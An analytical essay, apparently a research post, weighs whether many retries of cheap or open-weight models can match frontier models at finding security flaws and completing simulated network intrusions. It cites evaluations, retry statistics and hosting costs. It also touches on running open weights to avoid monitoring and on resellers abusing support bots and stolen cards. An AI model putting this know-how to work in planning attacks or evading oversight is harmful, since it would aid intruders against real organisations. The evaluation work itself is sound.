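A fleet of agents is better suited to searching for security flaws than to building a database. Agents can search each file separately, their results don't have to fit together, and one good find can make up for thousands of searches that find nothing.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model that it offered only to selected organisations. It said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. AISLE, a security company that had used its own AI system to find and fix flaws since 2025, then tested whether cheap models could find some of the same flaws.

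### Eight cheap models and a showcase flaw

Anthropic's main example was a flaw that had been in the operating system FreeBSD for 17 years. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, reports that AISLE gave eight cheap models the piece of code that contained the flaw, with some background, and asked each for an assessment. The models had no tools and each answered once. All eight found the flaw. The smallest, the open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, cost 11 cents per million tokens.

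A second flaw, a 27-year-old bug in the related system OpenBSD, was much harder. Only the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B explained it fully, and Kimi K2 explained part of it. Qwen3 32B had rated the severity of the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, but it described the OpenBSD code as robust.

Fort argues that security work consists of several jobs: choosing which code to examine, spotting flaws, weeding out false reports, writing fixes and, for an attacker, turning a flaw into a working attack. Cheap models are good enough for much of the spotting. They cost so little that a user can have them read all the code, while the user of an expensive model has to guess where to look. Fort therefore expects "a thousand adequate detectives" to find more flaws than a single brilliant one.

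This claim is about finding flaws, and Fort is more cautious about the models' ability to exploit them. AISLE asked the models how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw, and most gave sensible outlines. None found Mythos's solution to the main practical obstacle, but several proposed alternatives, which AISLE didn't test.

### Isolated code and false alarms

The most common reply was that AISLE had already done the hard part by isolating the code. AISLE had also included hints in some of its questions. Fort accepts that the results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an unguided search, but argues that a good harness would narrow the search similarly.

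Anthropic's result also came from a fleet, one made up of frontier agents. A commenter in the forum thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* quoted Anthropic's account of how Mythos found the OpenBSD flaw. The search took a thousand runs, which cost just under $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

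Another critic gave GPT-OSS-20B the repaired FreeBSD code, and the model still reported a flaw. AISLE then tested six models on the repaired code, three times each. The models wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs, and only GPT-OSS-120B was right every time. At that rate, a scan of 35,000 clean files would produce about 23,000 false reports. The actual number would probably be lower, because most clean files look less suspicious than this repaired code.

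Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, ran a wider search in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models eight tries each at finding the FreeBSD flaw in the whole file, and eight more with only the relevant function. The instructions gave no hint about the type of flaw. The table shows the number of runs in which a model named the right function as the main problem.

| Model | Whole file | Relevant function only |
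|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 8 | At most 4 of 8 |

Semgrep counts the last two as open models. Given the whole file, Claude Opus 4.6 named the right function in seven runs, but only after naming a different problem first. The OpenBSD flaw was even harder to find. Given the whole file, only Qwen3.6-Plus named the right function as the main problem, and only in one run. Given just the relevant function, DeepSeek R1 described the conditions for the flaw but concluded in at least one run that the code was safe.

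Semgrep concludes that finding a flaw is far harder than confirming one. Its test supports that conclusion but doesn't show that lagging models search worse than frontier ones, because the leading public models also failed when given the whole file. Semgrep concedes that running an open model ten times can still make financial sense if each run costs a tenth as much.

### Scanning a whole operating system

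AISLE answered the objection about isolated code by building a scanner that reads every file. As Fort explains in *System Over Model*, a cheap model first writes a short briefing on each file, then looks for flaws in the file, then reviews each suspected flaw several times. The model can search the rest of the code for particular words, but it has no other tools.

AISLE first tested the scanner on the file with the known FreeBSD flaw. Six models ran three times each and found the flaw in 13 of the 18 runs. On the repaired file, they made one false report in 18 runs. The repeated reviews or the briefings apparently removed most of the false alarms.

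GPT-5.4 found the flaw in all three runs with AISLE's scanner but in only two of eight runs with Semgrep's plain instruction. The harness therefore probably explains much of the disagreement between the two companies. But AISLE had tuned its instructions to that general type of flaw and already knew about this one.

A better test was the scan of the complete FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, which has about 35,000 files. The scan took ten hours with GPT-5.4 nano, a small closed model, and left hundreds of suspected flaws after the reviews. AISLE examined the 30 to 40 that the scanner ranked highest, and some were real. FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed at least one bug, and its security team began investigating a memory error that was about 26 years old. AISLE later gave three open-weight models the file containing the memory error, and they found the error in 9 of 10 runs.

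These results are the best support for the thousand-detectives argument, because nobody had told the models where to look. However, the severity of the 26-year-old error was still undecided when Fort wrote, so the scan doesn't show that cheap models find flaws as serious as those Mythos found. AISLE also used coding assistants, which may have run stronger models, to examine the top-ranked reports.

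The scanner also misses real flaws. AISLE tested it on 15 that it had previously found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The models reliably detected only a handful and never detected some of the others.

AISLE has a commercial interest in the claim that the system around a model matters more than the model, because it has built such a system. But by April 2026, outside projects had confirmed more than 180 of its discoveries, including 15 in OpenSSL and five in the data-transfer program curl. This shows that a company could find many real flaws without Mythos. It is weaker evidence about cheap models, because AISLE used a range of models, including Anthropic's.

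### A larger sample of one type of flaw

Tests on one or two famous flaws can't show how many others a model would miss. In August 2026, Semgrep ran a larger comparison on one type of flaw, where a program lets users access other people's data without checking that they have permission. The comparison, *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026), used four codebases in which human reviewers had confirmed 144 such flaws.

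| Model | Share of the flaws found | Share of reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (closed) | 38.2% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (closed, cheap) | 34.5% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 24.7% | 75.0% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 24.4% | 76.3% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 16.0% | 82.6% |
| Claude Mythos (closed) | 13.9% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open-weight) | 6.7% | 88.9% |

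Kimi K3 did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it found only about two-thirds as many flaws as Claude Opus 5. The cheap GPT-5.6 Luna found more flaws than the more expensive Sol.

Mythos's low score is poor evidence of how well it finds flaws, because Semgrep could run it only in an Anthropic harness that looks for many types of flaw at once, and scored its reports with a different method. The choice of harness can matter a lot, since the share of flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found varied 6.5-fold across three harnesses. The comparison therefore gives only a rough ranking of the models, and it doesn't show whether several runs of Kimi K3 would find the flaws that one run missed.

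### How far open-weight models trail on attacks

An intruder also has to exploit the flaws, often several in sequence. Government evaluators test this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to take over.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares open-weight models with earlier closed ones on ranges and on 70 shorter tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Models had five attempts at each short task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

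On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, matched models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated intrusion, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier for cyber tasks even when it came out.

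AISI found a wider lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025. So the gap had narrowed by mid-2026, more on short tasks than on long intrusions. AISI treats the result on long intrusions as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges.

GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the skill for a particular step or lost track of what it was doing in a long task. Retries would help mainly if it lost track.

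A more recent estimate points to the upper end of AISI's range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber abilities, matches the score that the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

### Kimi K3 and the value of one success

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026. It succeeded in one of ten attempts at The Last Ones, while the best closed models succeeded in six and seven of ten. This is the clearest case in which retries could close a gap. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best closed models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

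If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, it needs 22 independent runs for a 90% chance of at least one success. A model that succeeds 70% of the time needs two runs. Kimi K3's one success in ten runs also shows that it can complete the intrusion.

But ten runs measure a success rate very imprecisely. If Kimi K3's true rate were only 0.25%, there would still be a 2.5% chance of seeing at least one success in ten runs. If the rate were 45%, there would be about the same chance of seeing one success or none. Statisticians call the range between these two rates a 95% confidence interval. Each rate implies a different number of retries:

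| Successes in ten runs | Plausible true rate | Runs for a 90% chance, best estimate | Runs for a 90% chance, plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25–45% | 22 | 4 to about 900 |
| 6 | 26–88% | 3 | 2 to 8 |
| 7 | 35–93% | 2 | 1 to 6 |

A user planning a fleet of Kimi K3 agents therefore couldn't tell from this test whether to run four or several hundred. The test is better evidence that a gap exists between Kimi K3 and the best closed model than of how large the gap is. If both models had the same true success rate, a difference as large as one success against seven would occur only about 2% of the time.

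The gap between Kimi K3 and the closed frontier models of April 2026 is less clear. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, GPT-5.5 and an earlier version of Mythos Preview each completed the intrusion in three of ten runs. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten, a difference that could easily arise between models with the same ability.

### Exploits that Kimi K3 never completed

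Kimi K3 did much worse on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. The test measures how far models get toward a working attack using each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. The best closed models reached the highest level, running code of the attacker's choice, on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3 did not reach it on any.

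A success rate of zero can't be used to estimate how many retries a model would need. The true rate may be above zero, since a model with a 7% chance of reaching the highest level on each task would still fail on all 41 about one time in twenty, and 32 attempts per task would give it a 90% chance on each. But the result is also consistent with a model that could never reach the highest level on any of the tasks. Kimi K3 did reach lower levels, which is why its overall score was 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2.

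The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests why Kimi K3 may have real blind spots. If Moonshot used distillation, training Kimi K3 on answers from the stronger model Claude, Anthropic's filters would have blocked most answers about advanced attacks, leaving Kimi K3 few to learn from. The evaluators tested the closed models with such filters switched off. This explanation is speculative, but if it is right, extra attempts would help less than extra training.

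Irregular, a company that tests the security abilities of AI models, reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that Kimi K3 is the first open-weight model to complete a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. But it completed no challenges in FrontierCyber, where models look for unknown flaws in real products.

Closed models can complete some FrontierCyber challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14–17% of challenges at the three lower levels of difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra on 30–63%. Neither completed any at the top level. On CyScenarioBench, GPT-5.6 Sol had an average success rate of 27%, and GPT-6 Astra 59%.

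Irregular thinks Kimi K3 lags less in security knowledge than in the ability to stay coherent, recover from setbacks and turn partial progress into a finished attack. This diagnosis gives more reason than The Decoder's to expect that using many agents would help, because retries can make up for unreliable work if some runs succeed, though none did on FrontierCyber.

### Whether token limits understate open-weight models

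Kimi K3 had the same limit of 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones as the closed models. It uses many tokens at maximum effort, so some of its failed runs may have ended only because they reached the limit.

The objection is reasonable, especially since tokens from open-weight models usually cost less. At the prices AISI lists, 100 million tokens cost roughly 70 times as much with Claude Opus 4.6 as with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so equal token limits gave DeepSeek a far smaller budget in money. AISI also says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it did not adapt its set-up to them.

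The objection assumes that a larger limit would help open-weight models more than closed ones. But on AISI's short hacking exercises, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer closed models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did. GLM-5.2 also seems to have stalled at step 11 because it hit an obstacle rather than because it lacked budget. None of these evaluations gave each model the same amount of money and let the cheaper one spend it on longer runs or more runs.

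### The hardest network

The Last Ones has a weak route that its designers included for models to find. Zero Energy is a network with stronger security and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both Astra models took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that the typical successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours. Both models built or repaired their own tools and tested their own hypotheses, which AISI had not seen models do on its ranges before.

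According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards in these tests, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The network had automatic defences but no security staff watching it. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

Even so, the contrast between the models is a reason not to extrapolate from retries on easier tests. GPT-5.6 Sol was among OpenAI's strongest models in July, and by December newer OpenAI models succeeded every time on a network it had never taken over. A model only a few months behind can therefore have no observed successes on a task that a newer model completes on its first attempt.

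A week later, AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which reports tests of the model on three other new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November. The model did about as well on these ranges as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, and didn't refuse any of the tasks.

On one of these ranges, Doing Life, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The difference is too small to rank the two models. If Kimi K3.1 Pro's true success rate is 30%, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts.

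Neither model completed Zero Energy. If Kimi K3.1 Pro also had ten runs on it, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, so a large fleet might eventually succeed, though nobody has shown that one can.

AISI concludes that open-weight models still lag the frontier by broadly the four to seven months it estimated in July, but they have improved quickly. In July, the best open-weight model completed an attack on a weakly defended network once in ten attempts. By December, its successor completed an attack on a better-defended network three times in ten. Attackers who waited those five months for a new model may have gained more than they could have by running many copies of the old one.

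### One success against many visible failures

An intruder may need only one success, so the chance of at least one success in many runs would be the right measure of a fleet's power if failures had no consequences. But on a real network, failed attempts can trigger alarms, after which the defenders may block the intruder, repair the flaw or call the police. The Last Ones has no active defenders and does not penalise actions that would set off an alarm.

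A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose each run succeeds with probability p, and each failed run alerts the defenders with probability d, which ends the whole campaign. With unlimited runs, the chance of success before the first alert is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

The table compares an agent that succeeds in 10% of its runs, like Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, with one that succeeds in 70%.

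| Chance that a failed run alerts the defenders | Eventual success, 10% agent | Eventual success, 70% agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 92% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 69% | 98% |
| 20% | 36% | 92% |
| 50% | 18% | 82% |

As with an imperfect test suite, no budget can remove this limit. If one failed run in five alerts the defenders, a fleet of the weaker agents succeeds 36% of the time even with unlimited runs, about half as often as the stronger agent does in a single run. Running all the weaker agents at once avoids the problem only if one of them succeeds before the defenders respond.

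The values of d are invented, because these tests didn't measure how often each agent would have set off an alarm. The model also ignores alarms during runs that would otherwise have succeeded, and it assumes that both agents are equally noticeable when they fail. That assumption may understate the weaker agent's risk of detection. In *ASIWorld*, weaker agents often got past errors by brute force, and hundreds of rejected commands would be hard to miss on a monitored network.

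Alarms matter less to attackers who don't care which organisation they break into. If there are many similar targets, an agent that succeeds 10% of the time can break into about as many as one that succeeds 70% of the time by trying seven times as many. An alarm at one organisation protects the others only if they learn of it in time and act.

Targets also don't see failures that happen on the attacker's own computers, where anyone can search a copy of public code for flaws, or try to build an exploit for one, as often as they like. Retries are most useful for searching, where AISLE's cheap models already do fairly well. Private retries don't help a model that never succeeds at building an exploit, and Kimi K3 never reached the highest level on ExploitBench.

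## What a fleet costs in money, hardware and time

A failed attempt that nobody notices still costs money. Companies that host models charge by the token, so a model with a low price per token looks cheap. But models differ in how many tokens they use on a task and in how often they succeed, and the user wants successes. If an attempt costs c, checking it costs v, and it succeeds with probability p, one success costs on average

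(c + v) / p

A model whose tokens cost half as much saves nothing if it uses twice as many, or if it succeeds half as often.

### Break-even success rates

AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on its cyber ranges costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at advertised prices. GLM-5.2 therefore matches Opus on cost per success if it succeeds 54% as often, and DeepSeek V4 Pro does if it succeeds 1.4% as often.

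This assumes that all runs are equally long and that a reliable check costs nothing. The second assumption matters most for the cheapest model. If a person has to look at every result, that costs the same whichever model produced it:

| Cost of checking one run | GLM-5.2 breaks even at | DeepSeek V4 Pro breaks even at |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% of Opus's success rate | 1.4% |
| $10 | 59% | 12% |
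| $50 | 71% | 38% |

AISI also reports what the models spent on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, or 40% as much. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro $0.28, or 2.2% as much. So the equal-length assumption was a little hard on GLM-5.2 and a little kind to DeepSeek. These tasks were within easy reach of both models, though, and an agent that is struggling may use far more tokens. (AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosting companies, so the real costs may have differed.)

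According to Mozilla, DeepSeek raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times on August 16. Even if a whole run now cost 4.6 times as much, DeepSeek V4 Pro would need 6.4% of the $85 model's success rate to break even with it.

Willison quotes Anthropic's security researchers, who tested models on 100 tasks that involve turning a flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.3 fully hijacked the program in 4% of its trials and Claude Mythos Preview in 6%, so GLM-5.3 costs less per success if each of its trials costs less than two-thirds as much as one of Mythos Preview's. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded, so GLM-5.2's lower price is no advantage on these tasks.

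### Prices at the end of 2026

AISI's comparison uses closed models from November 2025 and February 2026, and frontier prices have changed since then. Dubach (2026), in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, published token counts from a coding session that can be used to compare prices. Over 115 requests, Kimi K3 read 13.64 million tokens and wrote about 82,000. Nearly 95% of what it read was text it had already read, which hosts keep in a cache and charge less for.

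The session cost $7.18. More than half of that went to rereading cached text and only about a sixth to output tokens, whose price people usually quote.

The table shows what the same tokens would cost with other models. Dubach calculated the figures for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The other three figures use list prices from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI, and exclude any fee for storing text in the cache.

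| Model | Cost of the session | Cost per 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $23.97 | $175 |
| Claude Fable 5 (July) | $23.92 | $174 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (July) | $11.96 | $87 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $11.40 | $83 |
| **Kimi K3** | **$7.18** | **$52** |
| GPT-6 Sol | $4.79 | $35 |

A run with Anthropic's strongest public model therefore costs about as much as AISI's older Opus runs. Fable 5.2's output tokens cost 2.7 times as much as Kimi K3's, but the session would cost only 1.6 times as much. The closed model GPT-6 Sol would have been cheaper than Kimi K3. Moonshot has since cut its price too, and Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Willison points out that GPT-6.1 Sol costs the same and Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much.

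In practice the models wouldn't use the same number of tokens. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, measured the average cost per task on its broad index. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $1.80, GPT-5.6 Sol $1.04, Kimi K3 $0.94, GLM-5.2 $0.32 and DeepSeek V4 Pro $0.04. On AA-Briefcase, its test of office work, Kimi K3 cost $10.57 per task, more than Opus 4.8, even though its tokens were cheaper. Kimi K3 took 83 turns per task, against 67 for Claude Fable 5 and 50 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz mentions a word-puzzle test on which Kimi K3 cost more than Fable.

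The strongest open-weight model was not especially cheap, but some weaker ones were extremely cheap. The DeepSeek V4 Flash model released at the end of July cost about $0.028 per task and scored almost as well as GLM-5.2. Thirty-seven of its attempts cost as much as one by GPT-5.6 Sol.

Closed models have also been getting cheaper. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries, and Artificial Analysis found that it matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the index at about 40% of the cost per task. Among cheaper models, Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) identifies the most capable model at each of 201 budgets, ranging from 1% to 300% of GPT-5's cost per task. An open-weight model was the most capable at 41% of the budgets in June but at only 3% on October 31. Two cheap closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, account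 for most of the change.

That could reverse quickly. In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was the best buy at nearly half of all budgets in the week it came out. Willison reports that Moonshot had set itself a deadline for releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, and Village's October snapshot came four days before it. Village also compares models by capability score, without retries, and uses the prices of hosted models.

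Still, in late 2026 an honest user who wants a cheap fleet would probably choose a closed model. Open weights let a hostile user avoid monitoring, so the relevant cost for that user is that of running the model unmonitored.

### What it takes to host Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. It uses only about 104 billion for any one token, but it may need different ones for the next, so all of them have to sit in the fast memory of graphics processors (GPUs). The file is 1.56 terabytes, so twenty GPUs with 80 gigabytes each could just hold it, with almost no room left for the text the agents are working on. The model also has to divide evenly among the GPUs. Hyperstack, which rents out GPUs, says 32 is the only number that works with 80-gigabyte GPUs. The company ran Kimi K3 on 32 H100 GPUs for $64 an hour at its "spot" rate, a discounted price for capacity that the provider can take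 back.

Newer GPUs have more memory. Lambda, another cloud company, ran one copy on 16 B200s, and NVIDIA lists Kimi K3 set-ups with 16 or 32 GPUs per copy. Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more, as quoted in Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026).

Hosting the model privately probably costs more than buying the same tokens from Moonshot, at least on a small scale. With 32 requests at once, Lambda's copy generated about 298 tokens per second in total and processed four times as many input tokens. At Moonshot's list prices for Kimi K3, an hour of that work would cost about $29, or $1.81 per GPU. Even an H100, an older type of GPU, costs $2 per hour at Hyperstack. A busy host can lower its cost per token by filling its GPUs with requests from many customers, and a private user with hundreds of agents could do the same.

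David Manheim argues, in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, that computing costs largely set the price of open models, so they can't be orders of magnitude cheaper than closed ones. Kimi K3's price fits this argument, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's doesn't. DeepSeek V4 Pro has more than half as many parameters as Kimi K3, yet in July its output tokens cost $0.87 per million, compared with $15 for Kimi K3's, according to Fortune (2026). DeepSeek's price rise in August may mean that it had been charging too little to cover its costs.

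### What different users can afford

A hobbyist can't keep 32 data-centre GPUs at home, but could rent them for five hours for $320. On their own hardware, hobbyists have to use much smaller models. Qwen3.8-27B runs on a good laptop, and in August it scored one point below GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's index, although GLM-5.2 has 28 times as many parameters. Willison calls Qwen3.8-27B astonishing but complains that it wildly overthinks by default, which is a particular nuisance on slow hardware. It solved only five of the 30 long coding tasks that Gu and Lin gave it to do alone, so its index score probably overstates its ability.

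A company would pay about $46,000 a month to run one copy of Kimi K3 at Hyperstack's rate, plus the cost of engineers to keep it running. A fleet of 1,000 agents, with 32 sharing each copy as in Lambda's test, would need about 500 B200s, or fewer if the agents spend much of their time waiting for tests or websites. That is a serious expense for most companies. It is a small one for a state, which may have more trouble getting the chips than finding the money. Moonshot ran short of capacity when it launched Kimi K3 and temporarily stopped taking new subscribers.

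Criminals may pay less than list price. Willison summarises Matt Lenhard's investigation of a market, mostly in China, that resells access to models at a discount. The resellers abuse free trials, route requests through companies' unprotected support bots, and sometimes use stolen credit cards. For someone who buys tokens this way, an open-weight model's lower list price is a weaker reason to choose it. But the host can still see what the buyer is doing and cut them off.

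### Saving time with parallel attempts

With enough hardware, running many attempts at once takes no longer than running one. Suppose each attempt takes an hour and succeeds 10% of the time. Starting 22 at once gives a 90% chance of a success within the hour, but the user pays for all 22. Running up to 22 one after another and stopping at the first success gives the same chance with an average of nine attempts, so it costs less than half as much but takes about nine hours on average.

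Running agents in parallel also gets more output from a private machine. A user of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, ran Kimi K3 on 16 H200 GPUs. The machine produced 16.8 tokens per second with a single request and about 147 with 54 requests at once. That is nearly nine times as much output, while the typical request took about twice as long.

Extra agents don't speed up a job in which each step depends on the one before. At 16.8 tokens per second, a single agent needs more than 16 hours to write a million tokens. Lagging models can also be slower than frontier models. On AA-Briefcase, Kimi K3 took 56 minutes per task, about 2.5 times as long as Claude Fable 5.

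Hosts sell faster service for some models. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi* lists 38.9 minutes per index task for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 17.4 for its high-speed version, which costs about twice as much. Anthropic sells a mode of Fable 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times as fast, also for double the price. Someone running the weights privately would need better hardware or software to get such gains.

### When frontier users buy more attempts too

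A user with access to a frontier model can also run a fleet. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of subagents, and sometimes more than a thousand. At the prices in the session above, Kimi K3 gives more successes per dollar than Fable 5.2 only if it succeeds at least 63% as often, assuming equal token use and free checking. That ratio is difficult for a lagging model to reach on hard tasks. A much cheaper model such as DeepSeek V4 Flash can fail far more often and still give more successes per dollar, provided it can do the task at all.

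Using METR's data, Toby Ord, who proposed the half-life model, found moderate evidence that the cost of completing the longest tasks agents can manage is rising exponentially, and that it is rising even per hour of the human work they replace. If so, only rich users may be able to afford the newest abilities at first. Older abilities, however, are quickly getting cheaper. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* estimated in August 2026 that a given level of capability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier.

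Ord's 2025 essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* argues that if AI progress comes to depend more on run-time computing, publishing or stealing a model's weights would matter less, because few people could afford to run the model at full strength. Laws that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing would also work less well, since a model below the threshold could become more capable when its user spends more on running it. Ord distinguishes this from run-time computing that developers use during training to make a better model, where the improvement ends up in the weights and anyone who downloads them gets it.

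The cost of running a model can hold back users with little money, but not for long if prices keep falling at CatalystNeuro's rate. At that rate, a fleet that costs $1 million to run today would cost about $33,000 to run a year from now.
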